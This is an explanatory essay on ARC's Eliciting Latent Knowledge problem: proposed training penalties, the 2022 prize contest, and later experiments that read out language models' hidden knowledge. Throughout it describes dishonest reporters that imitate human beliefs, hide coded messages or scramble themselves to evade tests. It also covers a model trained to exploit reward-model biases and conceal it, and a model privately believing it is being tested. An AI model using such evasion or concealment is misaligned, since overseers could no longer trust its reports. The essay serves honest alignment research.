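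The dictionary has to be this long only if the patterns have no shorter description, and one of ARC's more promising ideas was to look for a shorter one. The reporter could contain a few facts about diamond, such as that it is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the Earth's mantle, instead of a list of which configurations of quarks count as diamond. It would then search the predictor for something that fits those facts, and everything else people know about diamonds could be used to check the result. But the human simulator's version of "diamond" also fits what people believe about diamonds, so the search needs some way to exclude it. ARC wasn't sure that a simple way exists.

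### Computation time

A penalty on computation time is more likely to work, because the simulator must run inference over the whole human model to answer even one question, while the translator can look up the answer.

The predictor's size is a problem here too. If its net has 10¹³ nodes, almost any answer may depend on a great many of them, and reading them all takes a lot of computation even if each takes little. If the simulator took a fixed amount of time, it would always need less computation than the honest mapping once the predictor was large enough.

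However, the simulator's time isn't fixed, because it has to reason as well as possible within the human model. In the earlier example, the operator hides one trick among a hundred that a person might have thought of. If, to use invented numbers, checking each trick takes a million operations and translation takes 50 million, the simulator needs 100 million operations and the penalty favors translation. With only twenty tricks to check, the simulator needs 20 million and the penalty favors simulation. The outcome depends on how much hard inference the training questions require.

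Christiano and colleagues doubt that these questions would require enough computation to favor the translator. Problems that are too hard for the simulator, such as decryption, may also be too hard for the predictor, in which case they give the translator no advantage. Other shortcuts may also save the simulator more time than translation would.

Still, ARC considered this counterexample much less secure than the earlier ones. It couldn't rule out a clever set of questions that would give the translator a large enough advantage. Even if the fastest reporter only contained a direct translator, ARC thought the hardest part of the problem might be solved, since researchers could then try to extract the translator.

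### Reading the predictor early

The two reporters also depend on different parts of the predictor's computation. The human simulator needs the forecast footage, which the predictor computes last, while the direct translator needs variables computed earlier, such as the diamond's location. Researchers could let the reporter choose which of the predictor's internal values to read, and penalize it for all the computation needed to produce them.

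The penalties would also have to count the reporter's own computation. Otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the rest of the work without being penalized. ARC's detailed version gives the reporter only the inputs and the random numbers that the predictor used. The reporter has to recompute anything else it needs, and the penalty is the time this takes.

Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and much later the screen rips. The direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond. The human simulator has to wait for the end of the footage, because people will believe the diamond was stolen only if the screen rips.

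The breaker replies with a case where working out what people will believe takes less computation than working out what actually happens. A skilled thief first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it takes 40 units of computation to work out that the camera is rigged and 70 to work out whether the diamond is stolen. An honest reporter needs 70 units. A bad reporter can stop as soon as it finds an argument that either the diamond will be safe or people will believe it is, so it stops at 40 and reports that the diamond is safe.

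This shortcut causes no errors in training, because people's beliefs about the labelled cases are correct. If it ever saves time during training, the penalty favours a reporter that uses it. Such a reporter could be honest most of the time and still fail in the case the owner cares about.

### Fitting only one predictor

A translator is specific to one predictor. For example, it might check for a diamond by testing whether the 38th node equals the 187th, which would give nonsense in a predictor whose nodes were arranged differently. The human simulator needs only the nodes for the footage and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. ARC therefore considered a penalty on the logarithm of the number of predictors that a reporter works well with, added to the penalty on complexity.

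This is less arbitrary than it sounds. A translator contains a lot of information about its predictor, so someone who already has the translator needs few extra bits to describe the predictor. If a reporter works with N predictors, log₂N bits are enough to say which of them is the real one. The quantity to minimise is then

description length = bits in the reporter + log₂N.

Suppose the predictor takes 1,000 bits to describe, the translator 600 and the simulator 200 (these numbers are also invented). If the translator works with 2¹⁰ predictors and the simulator with 2⁹⁰⁰, their totals are 600 + 10 = 610 bits and 200 + 900 = 1,100 bits. The translator scores better even though its description is three times as long as the simulator's.

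A modified simulator can get around this by carrying a copy of the predictor. It makes a quick spot check that the predictor it is given matches the copy, then simulates a human if the check succeeds and outputs nonsense if it fails. Because it works with only one predictor, its total is its own length plus the length of the copy, or 1,200 in the example. That is still more than 610. But if the predictor took only 100 bits to describe, the total would be 300, below the translator's 600. In general, the translator can have the lower total only if it is shorter than the simulator and the predictor combined.

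A huge predictor can have a short description. Three rules govern every cell in the Game of Life, however large the grid, and a model of physics could likewise apply a few laws to an enormous number of atoms. This penalty would fail for such a predictor because its description is short, and the penalties on complexity and time would fail because the predictor is so large.

A useful predictor might not be that simple. It has to know how things start out as well as the laws they follow, and for a room with people in it, this includes a lot about human psychology. Christiano and colleagues do not expect this extra complexity to help the penalty select the translator, because the human simulator describes the human part of the predictor just as well, but they say the question isn't completely settled. They also see significant promise in this penalty when the reporter is much simpler than the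 predictor, which they think is probably the typical case.

### Comparing answers across many inputs

The last of ARC's five penalties applies to answers that are individually plausible but strange together. Suppose two plans involve nearly identical actions, and tampering is obvious in one but invisible in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case is probably a human simulator.

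There can also be strange correlations. The earlier plan repeatedly accesses a location in memory, a property we can call X. The vault has a 1% chance of stopping the thief. Given X, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering, while people assign it 1%. In both models, tampering and a successful defence are independent, and the diamond looks safe if either happens.

We can collect the two reporters' answers over many plans with property X. The direct translator reports the predictor's probabilities, which are 49% for tampering, 1% for a successful defence and 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.49% for both.

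The human simulator starts from the forecast footage, where the diamond looks safe with probability 49.51%, compared with 1.99% in the human model. People who see a safe-looking diamond assign a 50.25% chance to its really being there, the same chance to tampering, and a 0.0001/0.0199 = 0.50% chance to both. When no diamond appears, they conclude that it is absent and that there was no tampering. Multiplying each of the three chances by 49.51% gives the simulator's overall figures.

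| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering and successful defence | 0.49% | 0.25% |
| Tampering only | 48.51% | 24.63% |
| Successful defence only | 0.51% | 24.63% |
| Neither | 50.49% | 50.49% |

The simulator reports each event about 24.9% of the time, but both together only about 0.25% of the time. If the events were independent, both would happen in about 6.2% of cases, which is 25 times as often. The simulator rarely reports both because either event alone is enough to explain a safe-looking diamond, so people who accept one explanation have little reason to add the other. Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% for the simulator's chance of both events, but that is the chance given that the diamond looks safe. The overall chance is half that, which makes the discrepancy slightly more striking.

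People could penalise this negative correlation without knowing how X leads to tampering, or whether tampering occurred in any particular case. But they would first have to find out whether their own model overestimates or underestimates the chance that the diamond looks safe given X, because the direction of that error determines the sign of the simulator's correlation. In a real vault the two events might not be independent, for example because the system has resources for only one of them. ARC argues that the simulator would still add to the negative correlation whenever people underestimate how often the diamond will look safe.

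A bad reporter could learn to pass this test. It would start with the human simulator's answers, look for pairs of events likely to show a suspicious correlation, and adjust its answers in the opposite direction. It might even appear more consistent than the translator. Finding out which way people are wrong takes the most computation, since it seems to require running the predictor many times.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that a model of intermediate size could provide this information. Suppose the human model has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10¹²N. If compute is proportional to size, a million runs of the intermediate model use about two millionths as much compute as one run of the predictor. The bad reporter can then run the intermediate model many times and still use less compute than translation would.

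ARC called this argument very far from watertight. ARC only sketched the cheating strategy, and only for one family of tests. Random tests might make cheating hard, because the reporter doesn't know which other inputs its answers must agree with. Complexity theorists have found a similar effect, in which a judge with little computing power can verify much harder claims by questioning two witnesses who can't communicate than by questioning one.

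ARC still suspected that some cheating strategy always exists. If none did, consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. In practice, people often have several consistent stories and choose among them using other preferences, such as favoring simple theories that have worked before.

### The 2022 contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) publicly offered $5,000 to $50,000 in *Prizes for ELK proposals* for a training strategy that survived all the counterexamples described so far. A strategy could win even if ARC then broke it with a new counterexample.

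This standard was demanding because a strategy had to work in a world that combined all the earlier difficulties. The predictor could be arbitrarily large yet have a short description. People's beliefs could be predictable before the truth was. The thief could replace the vault's camera and controls with a simulation so convincing that nothing anyone did later would reveal the theft. The early steps of an undetectable attack might look nothing like those of any attack people had seen. Contestants could argue that some of these features were impossible or incompatible.

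The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reported $70,000 in awards after the first 30 proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* reported 197 proposals in all, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and ARC had a counterexample for every main family. One family trained a sequence of reporters for gradually stronger predictors instead of using penalties.

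Sam Marks proposed that the reporter should be continuous, meaning a small change in the world should change its answers only slightly. Suppose thieves try to put a fake screen in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so nobody can see it happen. The direct translator answers much as it did for the ninth attempt, while the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe".

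To penalise such jumps, training needs a measure of how much the world has changed. The most obvious measure, the change in the predictor's internal state, can be misleading. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely alters the sentence even though it describes a very different world, so a correct translator would have to jump too. Forcing the predictor to use a smoother representation doesn't clearly help, because the world itself contains jumps, as when a slightly faster ball clears a wall instead of bouncing back.

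Abram Demski's entry tested whether the reporter's answers correspond to causes inside the predictor.

1. Take a forecast and choose a question Q and a different answer A.
2. Find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter answer A.
3. Recompute everything that depends on the changed values.
4. Ask the reporter other questions, and have people judge whether the new answers are plausible.

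With the direct translator, the smallest change should affect whatever represents the diamond, and recomputing should then produce the natural consequences of a theft. The human simulator bases its answers on the forecast footage, which comes at the end of the predictor's computation, so a change there leaves little to recompute.

A predictor may not store a given fact in a fixed place, which would make it hard to say what the right change is. A bad reporter could also cheat by reserving a small part of the predictor's state as a signal. If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human looking at the footage. If someone has altered it, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded message, such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and simulates a human who has been told this. Writing the message takes a smaller change than producing a realistic theft inside the predictor, so step 2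 selects it, and the answers in step 4 then look sensible.

### Usefulness to a second AI

The most popular idea in the contest was to reward the reporter for giving another AI useful information. For example, that AI might have to reconstruct the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers. The direct translator passes on information about hidden events, while the human simulator leaves out whatever people couldn't infer from the footage.

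Answers can carry information without being true. A reporter could use its choice of words as a code. Even if it may answer only "yes" or "no", it can encode information in its answers to questions people can't check. Twenty such answers can carry 20 bits, enough for more than a million messages. If the true answer to each question is "yes" 99% of the time, twenty honest answers carry only about 1.6 bits on average, so a reward for useful information favours the code.

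The better entries required the answers to form a consistent story. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replied that a reporter could choose among stories that people would find equally believable. The reporter could hide a message in details that nothing else depends on, such as events on the far side of the Moon. Designers could avoid such irrelevant questions, but whenever tampering is possible, many relevant details are uncertain too. ARC gave these entries prizes because its counterexample needed a substantial extra assumption, that a reporter could encode the information easily.

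Other contestants tried the opposite, penalising a reporter if another model could easily adapt it to predict human behaviour. ARC's counterexample was a human simulator whose workings are scrambled. If unscrambling the simulator is harder than learning to predict people from scratch, it doesn't help the other model and so avoids the penalty. The scrambled simulator may still be simpler than the translator.

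Researchers have since built something close to the reconstruction proposal. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe another model's internal state in words and a second to rebuild the state from the description. If h is the vector of numbers that makes up the state and z is the description, training minimises the average of

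‖h − rebuilt(z)‖²,

the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in the states. Nothing in this formula requires the text to be readable, or its meaning to have anything to do with h. The researchers kept it readable by first training both models on ordinary summaries and then penalising departures from that starting point.

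The descriptions contained real information. When the researchers changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description and used the difference to alter the model's state, the model changed its rhyme about half the time. But the descriptions also included false statements about the text the model was reading.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested whether the statements had to be true. The experiment used the small language model Qwen2.5-7B and compared a pair of models trained in the usual way with a pair started on deliberately false summaries. The ordinary pair captured 70% of the variation and the other pair captured 68%, although 99.3% of the second pair's claims were still implausible at the end of training. Even in the ordinary pair, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% as training made the descriptions more useful for reconstruction.

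The experiment supports ARC's main objection, since a second AI could make good use of descriptions that were almost entirely wrong. It doesn't prove that the models invented a secret code. The false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may account for much of the reconstruction. The experiment also used a small model and asked about text, not hidden events.

### Making the predictor use human concepts

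Translation would be easy if the predictor already represented the world in human concepts. A commenter on the contest announcement suggested adding a term to the predictor's loss that rewards understandable internals, with neurons that correspond to things like diamonds, robbers and sensors.

One reply was that training might produce neurons that look meaningful to researchers but have little to do with the forecasts. A reward that prevented this would have to measure whether a neuron plays the right part in the computation, and nobody had defined such a measure.

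The more general objection is that a predictor restricted to human concepts may not be competitive. If the most efficient way to predict the world uses concepts that people don't have, the restricted predictor will be less accurate or need more computation. To answer this, a builder would have to show that for any alien model there is an understandable one of similar size that performs equally well.

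Another participant asked why the same objection doesn't apply to every penalty, since they all push training away from a fast, simple human simulator. The reply was that penalties on the reporter don't change the predictor. If training the reporter costs 10% as much as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's cost raises the total from 110% to 120% of the predictor's cost. If using human concepts tripled the predictor's cost, the total would be 310% of the original predictor's cost. A restriction on the predictor might add little cost, and developers might agree to accept some extra cost, but ARC wanted a method that didn't depend on either.

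A subtler entry made translation useful to the predictor. The predictor works for a while, translates its current state into the human model, and passes it to a second AI that reasons in human concepts. It then translates the result back and continues. An honest translation lets the second AI do useful work, but a translation that only simulates what people would believe doesn't help, because the predictor has already done the second AI's work.

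However, the predictor could get useful work from the second AI without giving it accurate information. It could describe an imaginary world in which a computer runs exactly the calculation the predictor needs, and indicate that everything depends on the computer's output. The second AI would work out the output, and the predictor would use it. The human model would then be full of claims about that imaginary world.

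A less bizarre failure would be to give the second AI views from imaginary extra cameras. These views would usually be accurate and help with most forecasts, but a good enough fake could look real on the extra cameras too.

### Where the counterexamples need extra assumptions

ARC was least sure of its answer to a contest entry that proposed compressing the predictor's state. A compressor reduces the state to a short summary from which a reporter can answer many questions, and training penalises the summary if another model can reconstruct the footage from it. This is meant to leave the reporter with facts about the world but not enough information to work out what people would see.

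A bad compressor could run the human simulator first and store only its answers. In principle this gives the shortest possible summary, because it leaves out everything that means nothing to people. But the simplest way to find the best code is to go through every world people might believe in, and even forty yes-or-no questions have about a trillion possible sets of answers. The Alignment Research Center said it wasn't clear that the bad compressor was computationally feasible, and that the proposal did seem to make a bad reporter's job harder. It expected the best practical compressor to translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others.

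The counterexamples to the time and consistency penalties are both weak because they require a reporter that can do something difficult, such as solving all the inference problems in the training set or keeping a false story consistent, more easily than it could translate. The counterexample to the complexity penalty is harder to avoid because it requires only a large mismatch between the two models.

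Christiano and colleagues at ARC hoped to use penalties that almost work. The bad reporter in the camera-rigging case may well contain a direct translator, which it uses whenever it can't find a quicker answer. If people knew which shortcuts it used, they could search for a translator that scores well when combined with those shortcuts, then remove the shortcuts before asking about the diamond. They won't know the shortcuts in advance, so ARC suggested using imitative generalization to learn them in a form people can use. This learning process would have to be about as efficient as ordinary gradient descent. ARC thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that the penalties could be improved enough for a typical bad reporter to contain a translator.

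## What experiments on reading out a model's knowledge show

The worst-case argument doesn't settle what happens when somebody trains a reporter for a real network on easy questions, and researchers have now tried this many times with language models. A language model predicts text, so the text it has read corresponds to the camera footage. The closest thing to a human simulator is a reporter that works out what a reader of the text would conclude. A useful test needs a fact that the model knows but the text doesn't reveal, and a comparison with a guesser who has only the text.

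*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that a training strategy with no preference among robustly capable agents isn't guaranteed to produce an honest one, even if every grade it gives in training is correct. The proof assumes that the developers and the agent use the same variables, so dishonest reporters are possible even without an ontology mismatch. It doesn't show how often such reporters occur, so experiments have to measure that.

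### Early probes for truth

The simplest reporter is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer and turns it into a probability that a statement is true. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, a way of finding such a probe with almost no labels. It takes a statement and its negation, to which the probe gives probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and minimises

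(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term of the loss makes the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, and the second stops the probe from answering 50% to everything. Truth satisfies both terms, but so does any other property that a statement has and its negation lacks, such as being what most people would say. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a critique along these lines in 2023. ARC's consistency penalty has the same weakness.

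Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a test in which a model's output sometimes differs from the truth. They fine-tuned (trained further) models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on twelve sets of yes-or-no questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contains Bob. With Bob in the prompt, for example, a model accepts an addition only if the first digit of the sum is one too high.

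A probe trained on Alice's answers could learn to track either the correct answer or the model's upcoming output. The two agree on every training example, as the direct translator and the human simulator do in the SmartVault. In the hardest test, probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied to the hardest quarter of Bob's.

Mallen and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best probe scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between a probe fitted to Bob's wrong answers (0.53) and one fitted to correct answers in Alice's contexts (0.87). When the name changed but the difficulty didn't, it recovered 89%. Probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the correct answer. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% when trained on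 Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on everything, as its inventors intended.

This is evidence that a reporter trained on easy questions can learn to answer honestly. But the fine-tuning used correct labels in Alice's contexts, so it had just trained the model to compute what the probe was meant to detect.

Later papers disagree about how well probes generalize. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes generally fail on new tasks, though some pairs of tasks transfer better than others. Difficulty explains part of the disagreement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) compared single facts ("The city of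 Paris is in France") with statements that require counting cities or doing several steps of arithmetic. Probes were reliable mainly for recalled facts and failed when the model had to compute and store intermediate results. In some early layers, a probe that was nearly perfect on plain statements got nearly every negated one wrong. It had apparently learned something about how sentences are worded, which no one could have discovered from its training data alone.

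### Reporters that answer in words

A probe answers only one question, but ARC wanted a reporter that can answer any question in ordinary language. Since 2024, researchers have built systems that closely resemble such a reporter. In LatentQA, researchers give a model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and record its activations during the conversation that follows. They then train a second language model to answer questions about the instruction from those activations. The researchers know the right answers because they wrote the instruction. This is close to ARC's baseline of training a reporter on easy questions and hoping it also answers harder ones correctly.

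Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) scaled this up to about a million training examples in *Activation Oracles*. They added yes-or-no questions about texts, and a task in which the reader predicts the words just before or after those whose activations it receives. The reader, or oracle, is a fine-tuned copy of the model it reads. Its prompt contains placeholders, where the researchers add the recorded activations to the oracle's own.

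Testing whether an oracle can report something it was not trained to report requires models with hidden knowledge. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), also by Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, extended this to three families of models. Some play Taboo, some act on knowledge of the user's gender while denying that they have it, and some follow a coded instruction that they never mention.

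The oracle named the Taboo word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the network. For the coded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The prompts didn't contain the Taboo word or the user's gender. The oracle was trained only on activations from the original models, so it couldn't have learned these secrets in training.

Looking inside the model wasn't always necessary, however. In every setting, the most effective technique Cywiński and colleagues tried was to write the beginning of a message from the user, such as "The secret is", and let the model finish it. The oracle matched or beat techniques of this kind in two of the three settings. It also answered when it had little evidence, because its training didn't teach it to express doubt. An owner asking about a diamond would have trouble with a reporter whose answers are wrong four times out of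 five but always equally fluent.

### Reading the text instead of the model

An oracle can also succeed by recovering the text from the activations and answering as any reader of that text would. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) showed that, for two models, answering from the text alone worked at least as well as reading activations on a standard set of questions, such as what the currency is in a country the text mentions. A LatentQA reader for Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64% from activations, and the same language model also averaged 64% when given only the text and the question. For Ministral-8B, the averages were 61% from activations and 68% from text alone.

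Li and colleagues then trained a separate network to reconstruct the text from one layer's activations, and had an ordinary language model answer the questions from the reconstruction. This method also scored about 64%. High scores on these questions are therefore almost no evidence of which kind of reporter the training has produced.

Their better test, PersonaQA, uses invented people. They fine-tuned the target model on biographies that give each person a country, a favourite food and other traits. Then they gave it text about one of these people that didn't state the traits, and asked the reader what the traits were. When the traits fit stereotypes about the person's name, the reader got the country right 72% of the time. When they shuffled the traits among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%, and its answers matched the original stereotypes better than what the target had learned. When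 the traits were themselves made up, the reader scored zero on all six questions.

They also ran the test in reverse, teaching the invented facts to the reader but not to the target. A reader that reported only what was in the target's activations should then have scored zero, but this one gave the invented answers 12% to 45% of the time. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the activations would have provided no basis even for a guess.

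Karvonen and colleagues made their own version of the shuffled test. Their oracles for openly available models scored about 14%, up from about 5% without training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 35%. Text inversion can't explain this improvement. But the openly available models could state over 80% of the facts when asked directly, so their oracles recovered only a small part of what the models could state.

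In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce text inversion by changing the training data. They split a model's written reasoning in two and had another language model write a question about the later part that would be hard to answer from the earlier text but plausibly answerable from the activations at the split. This and several technical changes raised the chance-adjusted score on their own tests from 0.244 to 0.435. They also asked the oracles why a model was about to abandon its line of reasoning. Even the original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 when it could read the last 50 positions, compared with 1.26 when it could read only the final one. The 2.10 was higher than the model's own score when given the whole text.

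The oracles still often invent things, but checking whether repeated answers agree helps. On Taboo, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time in this set-up, but when at least eight of ten answers agreed, the agreed word was right 94.3% of the time. Only about a fifth of the cases met that threshold. The check helps against random invention but would not help against a human simulator, because its answers would always agree with one another.

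A reporter's failure to mention something is also hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes wrong answers that occur because the activations don't contain a concept from those that occur because the oracle can't put it into words. It documents blind spots for particular concepts in fine-tuned oracles. A reporter might therefore never mention tampering because it can't express the concept, even if the activations contain it.

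### Knowledge that nobody planted

Natural language autoencoders are trained to describe a model's internal state in words from which that state can be reconstructed, so their main training needs no labelled questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried them on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. The model had been trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed biases in the reward models that companies use to score AI answers. Further training taught it to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An AI auditor with access to the descriptions could identify this hidden objective without seeing any of the training data. Sparse autoencoders, an older tool that breaks activations into labelled components, didn't reliably help.

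The documents about the study were not in the autoencoder's training data. But the autoencoder started out as a copy of the audited model, so it may have drawn on its own knowledge of the study, much as the reader in PersonaQA did. This hardly matters for an auditor, but it matters for ELK because the description may then report what the model knows in general rather than what it has inferred in this case.

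The same researchers also looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, a belief nobody had deliberately given it. Descriptions indicated this belief in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the belief never appeared in the model's output. There is no ground truth for whether the model holds the belief, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect it. They compared evaluations with real use, steered the activations towards or away from awareness of testing, and rewrote prompts to be more realistic. The measure generally changed as they predicted.

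*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that none of these checks establishes what the state means. A state that represents "this prompt looks artificial", or the formatting of a benchmark, would have changed in the same way. This is a small instance of the mapping problem, because two human descriptions fit the same internal state in every case anyone has checked. Telling them apart requires a case where only one applies, such as a real user making an artificial-looking request.

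The most convincing evidence that a reader can get at knowledge that experimenters did not plant in a model comes from *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026). Bazzani and Mossing chose facts that help with predicting text but that a chatbot has probably never learned to state: a blogger's age group, the era of a piece of prose, and the native language of someone writing in English. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B for each fact in 32 wordings, giving it either the text itself or descriptions of a few of its own activations while reading the text. The model was more accurate from the descriptions with almost every wording.

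Here the text-only baseline loses, unlike in the tests that Li and colleagues criticised. But the reason may simply be that the network that writes the descriptions became better at reading text than Qwen3-8B through its extra training, which began with summaries written by a stronger model. A fairer baseline would be a copy of Qwen3-8B with the same amount of training in describing text directly. The knowledge also wasn't deeply hidden, since Claude Opus 4.8 could do much better from the text alone.

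Bazzani and Mossing also found that every score rose over the first 100 training steps, but the score for historical period then fell while the reconstructions kept improving. To reduce false statements, they added a short final stage in which a language model acted as judge, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Claims that the judge could check became much more accurate. But checkable claims are again easy questions, and a describer that learned to say only what a reader of the text could confirm would have earned the same reward.

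A harder test is whether any of these readers helps explain ordinary behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of odd behaviours from unaltered models. In one, Gemma-3-27B misread a small computer program in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed "max" and "min" in the program to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. A second AI saw the original transcript and then predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It did no better with an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder than with the transcript alone. This held for two target models and three families of predicting AI.

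The readers usually mentioned both the thing edited and the behaviour, but when the edit made a difference, the autoencoder's descriptions stated a causal link in only 0.6% of cases. This result concerns why a model acts as it does rather than what it knows about the world, so it isn't direct evidence about ELK. But it suggests that success with planted secrets overstates how useful these tools are elsewhere.

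### Whether the tests contain a mismatch

All of these experiments bear on whether a reporter will be honest. They bear on ontology identification only if they contain an ontology mismatch.

| Test | Hidden fact | How the model came to know it | Ontology mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirky models (Mallen and colleagues) | correct answers to sums and factual questions | training with correct labels | none |
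| Secret-keeping models (Cywiński and colleagues) | a word, a gender, a coded instruction | training on behaviour that depends on it | none |
| PersonaQA (Li and colleagues) | traits of invented people | biographies in English | only in vocabulary |
| Hidden objective (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | that the model exploits known biases | documents in English | none |
| Belief in being tested (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | unknown | nobody planted it | possible, but nobody can score it |
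| Author's age, era and language (Bazzani and Mossing) | a fact about the writer | ordinary training on text | probably small |

To plant a secret in a model, researchers must first describe it in human terms, such as "the user is female." This design makes the mapping easy, because the fact is then useful for the model to represent and a reader made from the same model can already put it into words. Success shows that training can extract a fact the model does not state in its outputs, but it is little evidence about concepts the model has never needed to represent.

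Among the language tests, the invented traits in PersonaQA come closest to ELK's problem, and the reader failed completely on them. But there the reader lacked the target's words, whereas in ELK the person asking has a concept like "diamond" and the predictor may have no variable for it. "Favourite food" is also an ordinary human category, even when the food is imaginary.

Language models may be a poor place to look for alien concepts, because they learn from what people write. AlphaZero is a better candidate because it became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) nevertheless found that researchers could accurately predict the values of many human chess concepts from its activations. This counts against the idea that a system trained without human data will not learn human concepts. The evidence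 is limited, however, because people can see everything on a chessboard, and the researchers could label any position, so they never had to rely on easy cases.

AlphaZero also has concepts that people lacked. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes extracting some of these and teaching them to four leading grandmasters through example positions. All four then did better than before. For language models, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes freezing a model and training one new word to stand for a concept in some data. Both methods convey a machine's concepts to people, which gives some support to the hope that people can extend their own model of the world. However, the chess study had only four players, and its method looked for concepts in a fairly simple form, as directions in the network's activations. Teaching people a machine's concepts is also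 a different task from finding an existing human concept in a model that doesn't use it.

### An experiment on the mismatch itself

A direct test needs two models of one world whose true correspondence the experimenters know and the reporter doesn't. *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* gives a convenient set-up. The human has a set of possible states S with probabilities P, and a rule O for what each state looks like. The AI has different states S′, probabilities P′ and a rule O′, but both rules produce the same kind of observation. After observing ω, an ideal human answers a question q by

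HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)),

which means working out how likely each human state s is, given that it would look like ω, and answering from those probabilities. A human simulator computes this, while a direct translator has to convert the AI's beliefs about S′ into S.

An experiment could use the Game of Life for both sets of states, with cells for S′ and the table of objects for S.

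1. Train networks to forecast the number of live cells in each block from earlier totals. Keep the blocks small enough for a good predictor to infer something about individual cells. Use no human text.
2. Produce three predictors that forecast equally well. Give one an extra training task of naming the objects, so that "glider" is easy to find inside it. Train another on the totals alone. Penalise the third whenever a linear probe can pick out the objects, so that it has to store the same information in a more tangled form.
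3. Train a reporter for each predictor to say whether a glider is crossing between two blocks, using only cases in which an observer with the table of objects would be confident and correct.
4. Test the reporters on cases where wreckage from a collision imitates a glider's totals, so that the observer would say yes and the cells say no.

In those test cases, the predictor must be able to distinguish the wreckage from a glider. The wreckage should therefore later change the totals in a way that a glider wouldn't, and the predictor should forecast that change. Without this check, the reporter could give a wrong answer just because the predictor can't distinguish the two.

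The score needs a floor and a ceiling, as it did for the quirky models. The floor is a reporter that sees only the totals. The ceiling is a reporter with the same access to the predictor, trained on true labels for the hard cases too:

score = (accuracy of reporter − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For example, if the floor were 20%, the ceiling 90% and the reporter 55%, the score would be one half. A large enough reporter might ignore the predictor and learn the rules of the game from the true labels. Similarly, when Sutter and colleagues fitted maps to random networks, the maps themselves supplied the algorithm. So the experimenters should also train the ceiling reporter on a predictor with random weights. If it does well there, they should use a smaller reporter.

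Suppose the score is high for the predictor that learned to name objects and near zero for the tangled one, while the ceiling stays high for both. Because the two predictors have the same knowledge, the difference would have to come from its form, and ontology mismatch would have pushed training towards the human simulator. If all three scores were high, ARC's worst case would be less worrying, at least at that scale. If all three were low, the cause would be something other than the mismatch, perhaps the choice of easy cases.

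The tangled predictor is artificial, so a bad result for it wouldn't show that such predictors arise on their own. The predictor trained only on totals is more informative about that. Experimenters could repeat the test on it with larger objects and larger networks, and see whether its score stays close to that of the predictor that learned to name objects or moves towards the tangled predictor's.

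## When two models must share a concept

The tangled predictor in that experiment is artificial, and ordinary training may not often produce one. People form concepts that are useful to them. "Diamond" is useful because seeing a diamond on the pedestal at noon lets you predict much of what you will see there at one o'clock, and the concept would help a system that forecasts the footage in the same way. A strong predictor might therefore have to represent diamonds, however its network is built. The direct translator would then only need to find the variable that already represents them.

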